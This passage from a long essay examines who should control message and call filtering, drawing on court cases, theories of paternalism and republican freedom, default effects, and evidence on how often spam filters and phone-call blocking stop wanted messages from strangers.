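One reader replied that persuasion might become powerful enough to block deliberation. Small groups whose members trusted each other could still deliberate, but mistrust between groups would stop them from sharing what they learned. If one group found a better treatment for a disease, for example, outsiders would trust its report no more than any other persuasive story.

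Granovetter had described a similar problem fifty years earlier. The Italian community in Boston's West End was close-knit, yet it could not form an organisation to fight the urban renewal scheme that destroyed it. He suggested that the community might have consisted of tight cliques with few ties between them. He argued that people trust a leader when someone they know can vouch for them, and that without ties between cliques, enthusiasm in one does not spread to the next. If he was right, a neighbourhood can feel friendly to everyone in it and still be unable to act together.

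Wei Dai and Christiano disagreed about how much harm such isolation would do. Dai suspected that good habits of argument had spread largely because the societies that adopted them won wars or grew rich. He feared that without that pressure, beliefs would drift like fashions. He expected more than half of the future's potential value to be lost to failures of deliberation. Christiano guessed that about 10% would be lost to mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% to harder ones. He thought competition might prevent perhaps half of the first loss. He saw little evidence that societies get permanently stuck. Dai conceded that evidence about the far future is hard to find, but said he could already see people he knew becoming impossible to reason with. All these figures are guesses, but even Christiano's would mean a large loss.

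A defender of filtering can reply that open channels help people think together only if they carry honest arguments. If most incoming messages are attempts at manipulation, a group that closes its channels for a time may preserve the judgement it will need later, and the danger lies mainly in closing them for good. Christiano's preferred remedy is consistent with this reply. He leaned towards restricting some of the binding commitments that AI would make possible, because he worried most about people locking in a mistaken view. A similar rule for screeners would let a family filter as tightly as it liked, as long as its members, including the children once they had grown up, could loosen the filter later.

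## The case for leaving the choice to the recipient

The first two sides disagree about how much filtering is good for people, while a third view is mainly about who decides. On this view, recipients may filter as strictly as they like, for good reasons or bad ones, but the same filter is suspect when a government, a relative or a company imposes it. Nobody else has grounds to object if a man sends every unknown caller to voicemail, but if his phone company does it without asking, he has lost some control over his own affairs, even if he never misses a call he wanted.

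### The householder and the postmaster

American law endorsed much of this view in a dispute over junk mail. In the 1960s many Americans complained about unrequested sexual advertisements that their children could open. Congress passed a law that let people have the Post Office stop a company's mailings to them if they found its advertisements "erotically arousing or sexually provocative". Daniel Rowan and other advertisers sued. In 1970 the Supreme Court accepted that the law impeded the flow of ideas but upheld it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Rowan v. U.S. Post Office Department*. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a mailer's right to communicate stopped at the mailbox of an unwilling addressee.

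No official applied a test for indecency, although the law's wording suggests one. Burger noted that a householder could use the law to stop even a dry-goods catalogue. Officials only had to establish whether the sender had kept writing after an order to stop. The Court also found the procedure fair to senders, according to EBSCO's *Rowan v. U.S. Post Office Department* (2023). Giving householders the whole decision kept the government from acting as a censor, as it would have done if a postmaster had judged which advertisements were offensive.

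Five years earlier, in *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, the Court had struck down a law under which officials held back foreign mail they considered communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Addressees could still get the mail by asking, so both laws left them some choice. But in *Lamont* officials chose which mail to hold and treated silence as refusal, and the Court thought having to ask would deter people. Under the law in *Rowan*, the mail kept coming unless the householder objected.

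Justice William Brennan agreed with the *Rowan* decision but saw a possible problem if parents used the law to stop mail to 18-year-old children who lived with them. The same worry applies to a daughter who sets up a call filter on her father's phone. She may be right about the danger, but the calls are for him, so he should decide which ones to block.

*Rowan* supports blocklists better than it supports AI screeners. The householders in that case had usually seen one of a company's advertisements before they refused the rest, whereas a screener blocks messages from people the recipient has never heard of.

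### Choosing without knowing who is calling

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks, wrote in October 2025 that consumers have the right to choose which calls they answer, but "that choice is ...".

Recipients often don't know who is calling. The FCC's *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) explains that phone companies still look up callers' names in old, unreliable databases that some callers manipulate. Sender authentication is better at detecting faked numbers, but it often doesn't tell the recipient who is calling. A call gets the top authentication grade only if the originating phone company knows its customer and has confirmed the customer's right to the number. The FCC proposed that calls with this grade also arrive with a verified name. NCLC (2026), a consumer law group, and two allied organisations replied that even these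 calls are not always safe, because callers can rent numbers temporarily.

A verified name helps most when the recipient already knows the organisation. A stranger's name reveals little about what they want, so the recipient may still need a screener's help to judge the call.

The right to refuse also depends on how easy it is to refuse. The law firm Wiley describes new FCC rules in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*. From 25 November 2026, companies that send automated calls and texts may name one way to opt out, such as a website, and ignore requests made any other way. If someone opts out of an informational message, the company may also apply the request only to that category of message, whereas a householder in 1970 could stop all of a company's mailings with one notice.

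### Soft and hard paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, Gerald Dworkin suggests three conditions for calling an act paternalistic. The act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, that person has not consented, and whoever interferes does so only because they think it will benefit that person. People cannot consent to something they don't know about, so a son who quietly sets his mother's phone to reject unknown numbers is acting paternalistically, even if she would have agreed. No one is acting paternalistically if she chooses the same setting herself.

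Dworkin uses an example from Mill to explain the main division over whether such interference is ever right. A man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody there speaks his language well enough to warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, but must let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even then.

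The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed the soft version of paternalism. He held that when people are not acting fully voluntarily, others may step in to inform them or point out a flaw in their reasoning, but must then respect whatever they voluntarily choose. Android's bank check, which ends a call from someone posing as a bank and alerts the phone's owner, fits if the owner can still call back after reading the alert.

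Information is not always enough to make a choice voluntary. A woman who believes that the police will arrest her within the hour may understand a warning and still pay out of fear. In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) defines soft paternalism by whether the person chose the act "in a substantially voluntary way", which would allow a delay until she calms down. But a son could use this definition to call almost any of his mother's decisions involuntary by citing her age, grief or loneliness. One check is to ask whether he would let her decide if she were calm and informed and still disagreed with him.

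### Power in kind hands

Some philosophers object to power over other people even when nobody misuses it. They are called republicans, after a tradition from ancient Rome that has nothing to do with the American party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry uses the example of a well-meaning slave owner who mostly leaves his slaves alone. They are still not free, because he could begin whipping them tomorrow. Philip Pettit, the theory's leading advocate, defines freedom as nobody else having the power to interfere arbitrarily in a person's affairs. He told the magazine Persuasion about American colonists who still complained after Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, because Parliament had also declared that it could impose such taxes whenever it wished.

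A company that blocks only fraud today could start blocking a rival's advertisements or a party's appeals for money, a suspicion common in current disputes with Apple and Google. The company's good record would not reassure republican theorists, who want to limit the power itself, either through effective rules that everyone concerned knows or by giving control to the people affected. They also want somewhere to contest decisions. Rules alone are not enough, since a filter could follow published rules exactly and still turn away nearly everyone.

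The comparison with slavery is far too strong for a phone setting that the owner can switch off. But republicans treat freedom as a matter of degree, and their objection gets stronger as a filter becomes harder to notice, change or turn off. It is strongest when an older person's relative holds the password.

Critics reply that some unequal relationships, such as those between parents and children, are good. Republican theorists answer that such a relationship can be valuable as a whole and still improve when the stronger side has less arbitrary power, as family life did when children gained legal rights. A son who screens his mother's calls could agree on the rules with her, show her what he has blocked and let her sister settle disagreements.

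### Most people keep the default

This view is weaker when recipients never really choose. Columbia Business School describes a review of 58 studies with 73,675 participants in which making an option the default gave it an average advantage of 27%. Britain's broadband companies ran something close to a test of defaults on real filters, which block websites that parents may not want children to see. Sky (2015) published results for two ways of offering its filter to existing customers, and ISPreview, a British broadband news site, reported the regulator's 2014 figures for new customers.

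| How customers met the filter | Company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Email asking whether to turn it on | Sky | Under 5% engaged |
| Unavoidable question, "yes" already ticked | BT | 5% kept it |
| Unavoidable question, "yes" already ticked | Sky | 8% kept it |
| Unavoidable question, "yes" already ticked | TalkTalk | 36% kept it |
| Switched on unless the customer declined | Sky | About 70% kept it |

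Sky switched the filter on only for customers who had not yet made a choice, so the groups differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap between 8% and 70%. Neither number measures what families would want if they thought about it. Sky (2016) said that customers who were simply asked tended to ignore the question or click "no" without considering it, and many of the 70% may have given it no more thought.

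People do not always keep the default, as the BT customers who unticked the box show. *The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments and a meta-analysis in which the default had little or no advantage when people took longer to decide. A phone could therefore ask about screening a week after purchase, when the owner has had some unwanted calls and is not hurrying to finish setting it up. Some people will still not answer, and the company has to pick a setting for them.

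The best reply is to require clearer consent for stricter filters. The FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls, Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2019) allowed phone companies to block suspicious calls by default, because inertia stops willing customers from signing up. The companies must explain how they choose which calls to block, that they may block wanted ones, and how to opt out. An allowlist service, which blocks every caller the customer has not named, needs the customer's agreement first.

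Telling people about a default need not make it less protective. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well when people knew that someone had chosen it for its effect. The result also suggests that disclosure does little to make people decide for themselves. Even when disclosed, a default filter is still the company's choice, although the recipient can reverse it.

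### Messages the recipient never sees

The option to reverse a choice is of little use to people who cannot see its results. The FCC argued that customers' freedom to opt out of call blocking answers callers who believe customers want their calls, but a customer who never learns of a blocked call has no reason to opt out. Sky's web filter handled this better because the first time someone tried to open a blocked site, Sky invited the account holder to change the settings or turn the filter off.

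Message screeners can do something similar by keeping what they stop. Apple's optional folder for unknown senders lets the owner mark someone as known. Few people will read everything in such a folder, but checking a random sample can show them that the filter is too strict. If one blocked message in twenty was wanted, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of containing at least one wanted message, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. Most of the wanted messages would still go unread.

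Recipients can review blocked calls only if the screener first collects a voicemail or a transcript, which is another reason to question callers before rejecting them. Discarding messages without keeping a record is hard to defend on this view, unless the recipient has knowingly asked for it.

### Victims who insist

A deceived person may insist on hearing from the deceiver. Fraudsters encourage this, for example by telling victims that the bank's own staff are in on the theft. If the recipient's wishes always prevail, the screener has to put the fraudster's call through.

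People can prepare for this while they are calm. Pettit imagines that Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses to return them immediately, he is following her instructions, and she can still get the keys by waiting a day. Similarly, a bank customer could ask for a two-day delay on large payments to anyone new, with a call to her daughter in the meantime. Such arrangements protect people without giving anyone else uncontrolled power over them.

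A two-day delay that people set up for themselves would work well against a caller who threatens arrest within the hour. But an investment fraudster who has courted someone for months can wait two days, and can coach the victim to cancel the delay. Many people will also never get around to setting one up.

It is unclear what soft paternalism permits when a victim has heard the warning and doesn't believe it. If the man at the bridge is told of the damage and thinks his informant is lying, he still doesn't know that the bridge is unsafe. Someone who requires only a warning must let him cross, and must let the victim pay. Someone who requires that he accept the truth may hold him until he does, possibly indefinitely, which from his side is no different from hard paternalism. Requiring only a warning is closer to Feinberg's insistence on respecting choices, but some people will then lose their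 savings despite being warned. Laws that let banks or police override victims allow more interference to prevent that loss.

### Strangers who lose an audience

When recipients filter their messages, they also affect the people who wanted to get in touch. The basic reply, from *Rowan*, is that a sender's wish to speak does not oblige anyone to listen. On this view, if every householder in Struthers had put up a sign asking not to be disturbed, they would not have wronged Thelma Martin, even though she would have had nobody to give her leaflets to.

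That reply is weaker when one company's rule replaces millions of separate decisions. The advertisers in *Rowan* lost one address at a time and received an official order each time. If a phone company switches on a filter for ten million customers, one mistake can cut a small charity off from all of them, including those who would have welcomed its call, and the charity may never find out. The customers' right to refuse calls cannot justify this, because most of them have not refused any.

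Defenders of choice can answer that a company filtering for millions of people owes strangers an explanation, even though individuals don't. The FCC took roughly this position in 2019. It expected companies that block calls by default to give wrongly blocked callers a way to report the mistake and have it fixed. It also encouraged companies to notify callers they had blocked, and required them to treat competitors alike. The FCC predicted that honest callers would gain overall, because people who receive fewer junk calls answer the phone more often. Whether they do gain depends on how many honest calls the filters stop, and on whether people who have given up answering unknown numbers start again.

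## What spam filtering shows about losing wanted messages

Email has the longest record of software deciding which messages people see. The designers of early spam filters worried more about losing wanted mail than about letting spam through, and their calculations reflected this. Published tests suggest that good filters now stop very little wanted mail on average. But these averages are a poor guide to how filters treat mail from strangers, and a sender who gets no reply can seldom find out why.

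### Blocking by address

Every mail server has an IP address, a number that other servers see before any of the message. In 1997 Paul Vixie came up with a blocklist of suspect addresses that any server could check automatically, according to Madhavapeddy (2026) in *Self-hosting email the hard way from your own routable IPv4 block up*. Organisations such as Spamhaus and SpamCop later ran their own. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe the early blocklists as fairly open: their criteria were relatively clear, senders could contest a listing, and people argued about the rules in public.

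A server can refuse a message from a blocklisted address without reading it, which saves a lot of computing, but honest people may be using the same address. Several households can share one at the same time, and internet providers often reassign addresses to new customers. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) examined 151 public blocklists and found reused addresses on 53% to 60% of them. A listing could affect as many as 78 legitimate users, for up to 44 days. However, APNIC's *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020) reports that 68% of the listed shared addresses had only two detectable users, although the researchers could detect only people who used the file-sharing system BitTorrent. These figures count the people who could be affected and don't show how many emails were lost.

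Careful operators look for agreement between blocklists. Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who has helped run a small mail server since the 1990s, set it to reject any address that Spamhaus lists, but to reject other addresses only if two less trusted lists agree. The server also uses greylisting, which turns away each unfamiliar sender once with a request to try again later. Legitimate servers retry after a few minutes, so a stranger's message is only briefly delayed, while many spam programs move on to another target.

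### Weighing the words

In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), Sahami, Dumais and colleagues trained a filter on mail that users had already sorted. The filter learned how often each word appeared in junk and in legitimate mail, then used Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability, to combine the evidence in a new message. It also used about 35 phrases, such as "FREE!", and about 20 other clues, including the time of day and whether the recipient's mail program recognised the sender's address.

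The researchers thought that losing a legitimate message was far worse than reading junk, so their filter classified a message as junk only if the probability exceeded 99.9%. Under the blocking rule V / (V + L), that threshold implies that a lost message is 999 times as bad as a missed piece of junk. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, set his own filter's threshold at 90%, which implies that a lost message is nine times as bad. As a further safeguard, he counted every word in his wanted mail twice, so the filter rated words as less indicative of junk than the raw counts implied. Researchers who compare filters have used the same two ratios, 9 and 999, according to *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016).

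Fraud reverses these ratios, which is why the threshold in the earlier example of a $900 scam was only 10%. Most spam wastes only a few seconds, so a filter can deliver doubtful messages with little harm. A screener that applies a fraud threshold to all mail will lose many more wanted messages.

### The same words from a friend and a stranger

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so that the odds of spam are 1 to 1 before the filter reads anything. One word in a message occurs in 40% of spam and 1% of wanted mail. Another occurs in 10% of spam and 5% of wanted mail. If the words occur independently of each other within each kind of mail, Bayes' rule multiplies the ratios:

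odds of spam = 1 × (0.40 / 0.01) × (0.10 / 0.05) = 1 × 40 × 2 = 80 to 1

The probability of spam is 80 / 81, or about 98.8%.

Suppose the sender and recipient have written to each other before, and such a history is a thousand times more common with wanted mail than with spam. The odds of spam fall to 80 / 1,000, or 0.08 to 1, and the probability falls to 0.08 / 1.08, or about 7%. With Graham's 90% threshold, the filter would deliver this message but block the same one from a stranger.

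The odds that a stranger's message is spam are higher than 80 to 1, because the lack of earlier correspondence is also evidence. If half of wanted mail comes from earlier correspondents but only one spam message in 2,000 does, spam is about twice as likely as wanted mail to come from a new sender, which raises the odds to about 160 to 1.

The early safeguards help the stranger to different degrees. Graham's double counting halves the ratio for each word, which lowers the odds from 80 to 1 to 20 to 1, a 95% probability of spam, so the filter still stops the message. The 99.9% threshold requires odds above 999 to 1, so the message gets through, but so does a good deal of spam. Words in real emails are also not independent. An email that mentions a mortgage is likely to mention interest rates too, and a filter that counts both as separate evidence produces probabilities that are too extreme.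 Sahami and colleagues doubted that their filter's probabilities were very accurate, but judged the threshold reasonable after examining the values the filter gave.

Graham argued against treating unknown addresses more strictly, because an old friend may write from a new one. He wanted each person to have a filter trained on their own mail. He received many emails about the programming language Lisp, and no spam mentioned it, so the word worked as a kind of password that could let through strangers who shared his interests.

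### Sender reputation

From the mid-2000s, criminals sent spam through networks of hijacked home computers, and the large mail providers responded with shared classifiers trained on mail from many customers. Gamba and colleagues report that these classifiers gained a growing advantage as the providers collected more data, but that senders get no explanation when a message fails.

A history of good conduct is useful only if spammers can't exploit it by faking an address, so providers also authenticate senders. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature to each message. DMARC checks that the domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line, and lets the domain's owner specify what should happen to mail that fails. Providers can then attach a reputation to the domain as well as to the IP address.

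Google's *Email sender guidelines* require all senders to authenticate their mail with SPF or DKIM. Bulk senders, who send 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts, must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC. They must also include one-click unsubscribe in marketing mail and, according to the security company Red Sift (2025), keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* announced stricter enforcement from November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections. Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) pointed out that the requirements had not changed.

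Fraudsters can still send email through a reputable service. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) describes a phishing email sent through the notification system of Jira, a legitimate business tool, so that it carried a valid signature from Jira's maker. Another came from a Microsoft 365 account that criminals had probably hijacked, and it passed all three checks. A filter that relies heavily on reputation will tend to miss such messages, and it makes it hard for honest senders without a reputation to get through.

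### Measured error rates

The best recent figures come from the same review by the testing organisation Virus Bulletin. Răileanu and Luca sent 97,781 spam messages and 1,177 wanted ones through 11 filters over 16 days in May 2026. Nine of the filters missed less than 1% of the spam and blocked none of the wanted messages. Most older figures come from people measuring their own filters. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) gives Graham's results for his own filter, and *The mail you want, not the spam you don’t* (Somanchi, 2015) gives Google's for Gmail.

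| Filter | Who measured it | Wanted mail stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Early Bayesian filter, 1998 | Sahami and colleagues | 3 of 177 (1.7%) |
| Graham's filter, 2003 | Graham | 5 of about 7,740 (0.06%) |
| Gmail, 2015 | Somanchi, for Google | Under 0.05% |
| Nine filters, 2026 | Răileanu and Luca | 0 of 1,177 each |
| Rspamd Premium, 2026 | Răileanu and Luca | 2 of 1,177 (0.17%) |
| Rspamd, open-source version, 2026 | Răileanu and Luca | 39 of 1,177 (3.3%) |

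A filter that scores zero may still block some wanted messages. One that blocks 1 in 400 has about a 5% chance of letting all 1,177 through. The published results also leave out half of the products Virus Bulletin tested, because their makers chose private testing. Makers of weak products presumably had more reason to choose it. Neither Gmail nor Outlook appears in the results.

Google's figure is 11 years old, and it counts only wanted mail that reached the spam folder, not mail that Gmail refused outright. In a later post answering bulk senders, including shops, charities and political groups, Google says it blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but that number doesn't measure how much wanted mail Gmail loses.

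An average can also hide a high error rate for strangers. Suppose 2% of a person's wanted mail comes from strangers and all of the filter's mistakes fall on that 2%. If the overall error rate is 0.05%, the filter blocks one in 40 wanted messages from strangers. None of the tests in the table gives a separate error rate for strangers.

The 1998 filter lost two news stories and a piece of junk that someone had forwarded with a comment, none of them important. Graham's filter lost two company newsletters, a notice about a delayed order, a party reminder, and an email from someone in Egypt who wrote entirely in capitals. Capitals were common in Nigerian scam emails, so the filter treated them as evidence of fraud. Graham considered losing that email a bad mistake, but thought that word filters mostly lose messages people can do without. He wrote that blocklists, in contrast, stop mail from people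 who merely "chose the wrong ISP" (internet provider).

### Why lost mail is hard to count

Graham predicted in 2002 that better filters would make the remaining mistakes more dangerous, because people would stop checking what the filter had caught. Google has encouraged them to stop: Czajka (2012), in *Learn why a message ended up in your spam folder*, wrote that Gmail users should "never have to look" in that folder. Czajka also announced that Gmail would show a brief reason above each message in the folder, but this helps only recipients who look. A filter that learns from users' corrections also can't learn from mistakes that nobody notices, so a provider's own records probably understate its errors.

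Senders often know even less. If a provider rejects a message, the sender's server normally gets an error. If the provider accepts the message and then files it as junk, the sender hears nothing, just as when a recipient reads the email and doesn't answer. Google and Microsoft offer tools for monitoring delivery, but Juvonen, who runs a small server, signed up for them and saw no data because the server sent too little mail.

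Domain owners can also ask providers for regular DMARC reports on mail sent in their name. One from Yahoo showed Madhavapeddy that four messages had failed authentication and that Yahoo had treated them as suspect. He had probably written to a French institute's mailing list, which altered the messages slightly when it forwarded them. Without the report he would have had no reason to think anything was wrong. But these reports cover only authentication, so they don't help a sender whose message passes the checks and then goes to the junk folder because of its wording.

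Outside researchers can't easily fill the gap, because real mail is private. The tests in *Spam filter analysis* used simulated mail because the people likely to share their real mail, such as university staff, are a small and unusual group.

AI sorting may add losses that an ordinary error count would not include, such as delivered emails that Gmail's AI Inbox leaves out of its briefing. In January 2026, Spam Resource wrote that it was too soon to know how the feature would affect senders. It noted that only about half of email users had inbox tabs switched on in 2024. Many people may ignore the new view too.

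### Running a small mail server

People who run their own email servers disagree about how often their mail gets blocked. In 2022 Carlos Fenollosa announced that he had given up running his. Hackaday (2022) summarised his complaint that large providers block whole ranges of addresses when they find a spammer in one, which also blocks the honest servers in that range. One reader replied that they had been blocked once in 20 years. Juvonen quotes Migadu, a small email company, which found that some servers rejected its correct mail only because it sent so little. Reputation systems suit large, steady senders, and a person who writes a few emails a week may never send enough to earn a good record.

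Madhavapeddy's account from June 2026 is more encouraging, since delivery to Gmail and Outlook now seems reliable. But he had advantages most people lack. He has almost 30 years of practice, and a friend in France obtained a fresh block of 256 addresses for him so that he wouldn't inherit a previous user's bad reputation. Getting the block took almost a year. He also had to get at least six entries right in the internet's public directory of domains. His new setup had been running for only a few weeks when he wrote.

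Mail operators are more likely to make exceptions for large senders. Apple's mail servers don't retry from the same address, so greylisting could delay their mail for hours. Madhavapeddy therefore exempted Apple's whole range of nearly 17 million addresses. Few large providers would change their rules for a server that handles one family's mail.

The burden on small email operators has clearly grown. *Not that Simple* (Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues, 2022) counts nearly 500 technical documents related to email and its security, up from fewer than 100 two decades earlier. *An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises* (2024) cites a study of popular domains between 2017 and 2021, in which Google handled the mail for 28.5% and Microsoft for 10.8%. The paper suggests that large providers may contribute to this concentration by blocking addresses, but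 price and convenience could also explain much of it. There seems to be no good estimate of how much honest mail from small servers goes missing.

### Open in principle

Filtering has succeeded in keeping email usable. Gamba and colleagues report that much less spam reaches inboxes at the major providers than in the mid-2000s. Email also remained open in principle, since Madhavapeddy could set up his server without a central authority's approval. Graham expected filters to make most spammers give up. He calculated that a filter that stops 95% of spam makes it 20 times as expensive for spammers to reach the same audience, much as a charge on each message would. But most spammers didn't give up, and most incoming connections to Madhavapeddy's server still come from networks of hijacked computers, so email still needs its filters.

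Senders lost much of their ability to dispute filtering rules. In the years of public blocklists, they could challenge the criteria in open forums. Today M3AAWG, an industry group with restricted membership and private proceedings, coordinates much of the policy on mail delivery. Gamba and colleagues conclude that inboxes improved while the organised ability to contest filtering collapsed, but they leave open whether the improvement required the collapse. The precedent therefore supports accurate filtering at large scale, but it gives no good reason to deny senders an explanation or an appeal.

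Most people have little reason to notice the change. When they write to a stranger from a Gmail or Outlook account, they rely on the provider's reputation instead of building their own. They also depend on that provider to keep vouching for them.

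## How often call blocking stops wanted callers

Phone companies cannot check what a caller will say the way a filter checks the text of an email, so they judge a call mainly by its number and the network it came through. An honest caller can look suspicious by both measures. The FCC has let American phone companies block suspicious calls by default since 2019, but it is hard to find neutral figures on how many wanted calls they stop. The available evidence suggests that strangers lose many more listeners because people distrust their calls than because phone companies block them.

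### From the clinic to the patient

Suppose a clinic phones a patient about a test result. The clinic's phone company, or originating carrier, signs the call under STIR/SHAKEN, the American system for authenticating phone numbers, by attaching a digital record. The record contains the carrier's name, the number the clinic is calling from, and one of three grades. The carrier gives an A if it knows the clinic and has confirmed the clinic's right to use the number, and a B if it knows the clinic but hasn't confirmed that right. A C means the carrier can confirm neither, which is common when a carrier passes on a call from abroad.

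The record travels with the call through any networks in between. The patient's carrier then uses a published key to check who signed the record and whether anyone has altered it. Only carriers with a valid certificate can sign. Certificates expire, so carriers must keep showing that they are still allowed to take part, according to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026).

An analytics firm then scores the number for the receiving carrier, using the signature, complaints and calling patterns. Depending on the score, the carrier delivers the call unlabelled, adds a label such as "Scam Likely", or blocks it. The clinic may ring 300 patients in a morning, and most calls may end within seconds because nobody picks up. A fraudster's calls can look much the same. A label could make the problem worse, because if fewer patients answer, the clinic's calls get shorter and look more suspicious.

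### What a signature proves

An A grade shows that the caller has a right to use the number, but not what the caller wants. *Attorney General Formella Pushes Federal Government to Further Crackdown on Illegal Robocalls* (New Hampshire Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that scammers can no longer easily fake the numbers of real companies and government agencies, so they now use real numbers. The FCC (2025) found that robocallers were getting around authentication with the help of internet phone companies that have access to numbers. A fraudster who rents a number this way can get an A without anyone breaking the signing rules.

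Some carriers also give the top grade, an A, to calls that should not have it. TNS (2026), an analytics firm, reports that 17% of confirmed calls from faked numbers had an A. It also tagged as unwanted 10% to 12% of the calls that passed the signature check. The FCC cites an estimate that 89.4% of calls from the ten most prolific sources of robocalls had an A. By comparison, TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from January 2026* (2026) shows that 44.9% of calls arrived with a signature and 29.7% with an A, so about two thirds of signed calls had an A. These figures suggest that an A is weak evidence that a caller is honest, though they come from different data and some robocalls are lawful.

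A missing signature is also weak evidence of fraud. Calls lose their signatures when they cross older equipment that does not use internet technology. TNS found that the seven largest carriers sign about 85% of the traffic they hand to other carriers, while smaller ones sign about 20%. Calls from a clinic that uses a small phone company are therefore more likely to reach the patient's carrier unsigned. Even a caller who displays a false number can have a legitimate reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) gives the example of a domestic violence shelter that hides its real number.

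Acting against the carriers that let fraud in can stop more of it without scoring every stranger more harshly. ZipDX, a telecoms company, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed. Carriers earn money from the calls they pass on, so some have little reason to question where those calls come from. In May 2026 the FCC proposed that every carrier collect and verify information about the companies that send it calls, and cut off those that cause trouble. Honest customers of a disconnected carrier would have to find another one, but they would at least know that something had gone wrong.

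### Adoption and call volume

All American carriers must use STIR/SHAKEN on the internet-based parts of their networks unless they have an exemption. *Ringing in Our Fears 2025*, a report for the consumer group PIRG (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025), found that of 9,242 phone companies that had filed with the FCC, 44% had installed the system completely, 18% partly and 31% not at all, while the rest gave no status. The share with complete installation had been 47% a year earlier, and PIRG's Colorado branch put it at 42% in an October 2026 release carried by Targeted News Service.

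The decline may partly reflect more honest reporting. In January 2025 the FCC approved a $10,000 penalty for false filings, and Murray and colleagues suspect that some earlier filings were inaccurate. STI-GA (2026), the body that governs the system, described 2025 as a year of unprecedented growth but counted a little over 1,900 participating providers. That is fewer than half the number that told the FCC they had finished installing the system. Counting companies makes adoption look worse than it is for most callers, because a few large carriers handle much of the traffic.

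Robocalls remain common despite blocking. U.S. consumers received just over 4.25 billion in June, according to YouMail (2026). The Congressional Research Service estimated that a similar total in April came to about 13 calls per person. These totals include calls many people want, such as appointment reminders and notices of school closures. Murray and colleagues classed about 57% of robocalls in 2025 as scams or telemarketing, an average of 2.56 billion a month, up from 2.14 billion in 2024. PIRG's latest figure is just over 2.1 billion, apparently also per month, which would put unwanted calls back at roughly their 2024 level.

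That fall may not last. The Congressional Research Service notes that robocalls often decrease after a new countermeasure, then rise again as callers find ways around it. Complaints have fallen more, though this may be partly because some people stopped complaining. The FTC reported about 48% fewer complaints about unwanted calls in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2021, although they had risen over the previous year.

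### The Number Sentry study

The most detailed error figures come from a study by Number Sentry, a company that works on call labelling. The company tracked more than 220,000 calls from 561 numbers over three weeks. It considered all the callers lawful, but carriers blocked more than 21% of their calls. More than 25% of the remaining calls arrived with a label, and Number Sentry judged more than 24% of those to be mislabelled. That means about 5% of all the calls reached people with a label it considered wrong.

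The callers were debt collectors. Their trade association, ACA International (2020), used the results in comments it filed with the FCC that February, while asking the commission to withdraw its permission for default blocking. ACA stressed that Number Sentry had done the study independently, but both organisations had an interest in showing that blocking was unreliable.

The study also measures lawful calls, whether or not people wanted them. Many people would be glad to miss a call from a debt collector, so the 21% is not the share of wanted calls that carriers wrongly blocked. But some of those people needed the call, for instance to explain that the collector had the wrong person or to settle a debt before it reached court. Debt collectors probably attract more complaints than clinics or couriers, and complaints lower a number's score, so the block rate for an ordinary stranger could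 be much lower.

The study is also closer to a test of 561 numbers than of 220,000 separate calls, because a carrier that blocks one call from a number will probably block others from it. On the other hand, each number made only about 19 calls a day on average. If that average is typical, carriers can block callers who make far fewer calls than a mass robocaller would.

Number Sentry's most useful finding may be that 12.6% of the numbers changed their blocked or labelled status each month. If every number were equally likely to change, and the months were independent, about 80% would change at least once in a year (1 − 0.874¹²). In practice the same numbers probably change repeatedly, and the monthly rate is only an estimate from a three-week study. Even so, a business that finds its number is neither blocked nor labelled cannot assume that its calls will get through a few months later.

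### Newer evidence on mistakes

More recent evidence is mostly individual cases. Commsrisk's *T‑Mobile Gives Legitimate Business ‘Runaround’ over Scam Call Label* describes Dallas by Definition, a 19-employee market research firm that has run focus groups for 35 years. T-Mobile began playing a scam warning to its customers when they called the firm or received its calls. The firm could not find anyone at T-Mobile to fix the problem until a local television station covered the story. T-Mobile said its technology "occasionally" flags legitimate numbers. Commsrisk, a trade site hostile to the labelling industry, replied that nobody independently monitors how often this happens.

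Its other example is harder to explain as a disagreement about which calls people want. Keith Buell, a lawyer at Numeracle, which helps businesses correct call labels, answered a call that his T-Mobile phone had marked "Scam Likely". The caller worked for a contractor that collected equipment for Verizon, and Buell could have faced a $350 charge if he had not returned his equipment. Verizon was also wrongly labelling the contractor's number as potential spam to its own customers, while AT&T gave it no label.

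In September 2026 the FCC proposed a public scorecard to show how well phone companies protect their customers from robocalls. One possible measure is how often each company blocks legitimate calls. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Robocall Scorecard* (2026) asks the public for the best sources of data on these mistakes. The FCC apparently still had no reliable error rate of its own seven years after it allowed default blocking.

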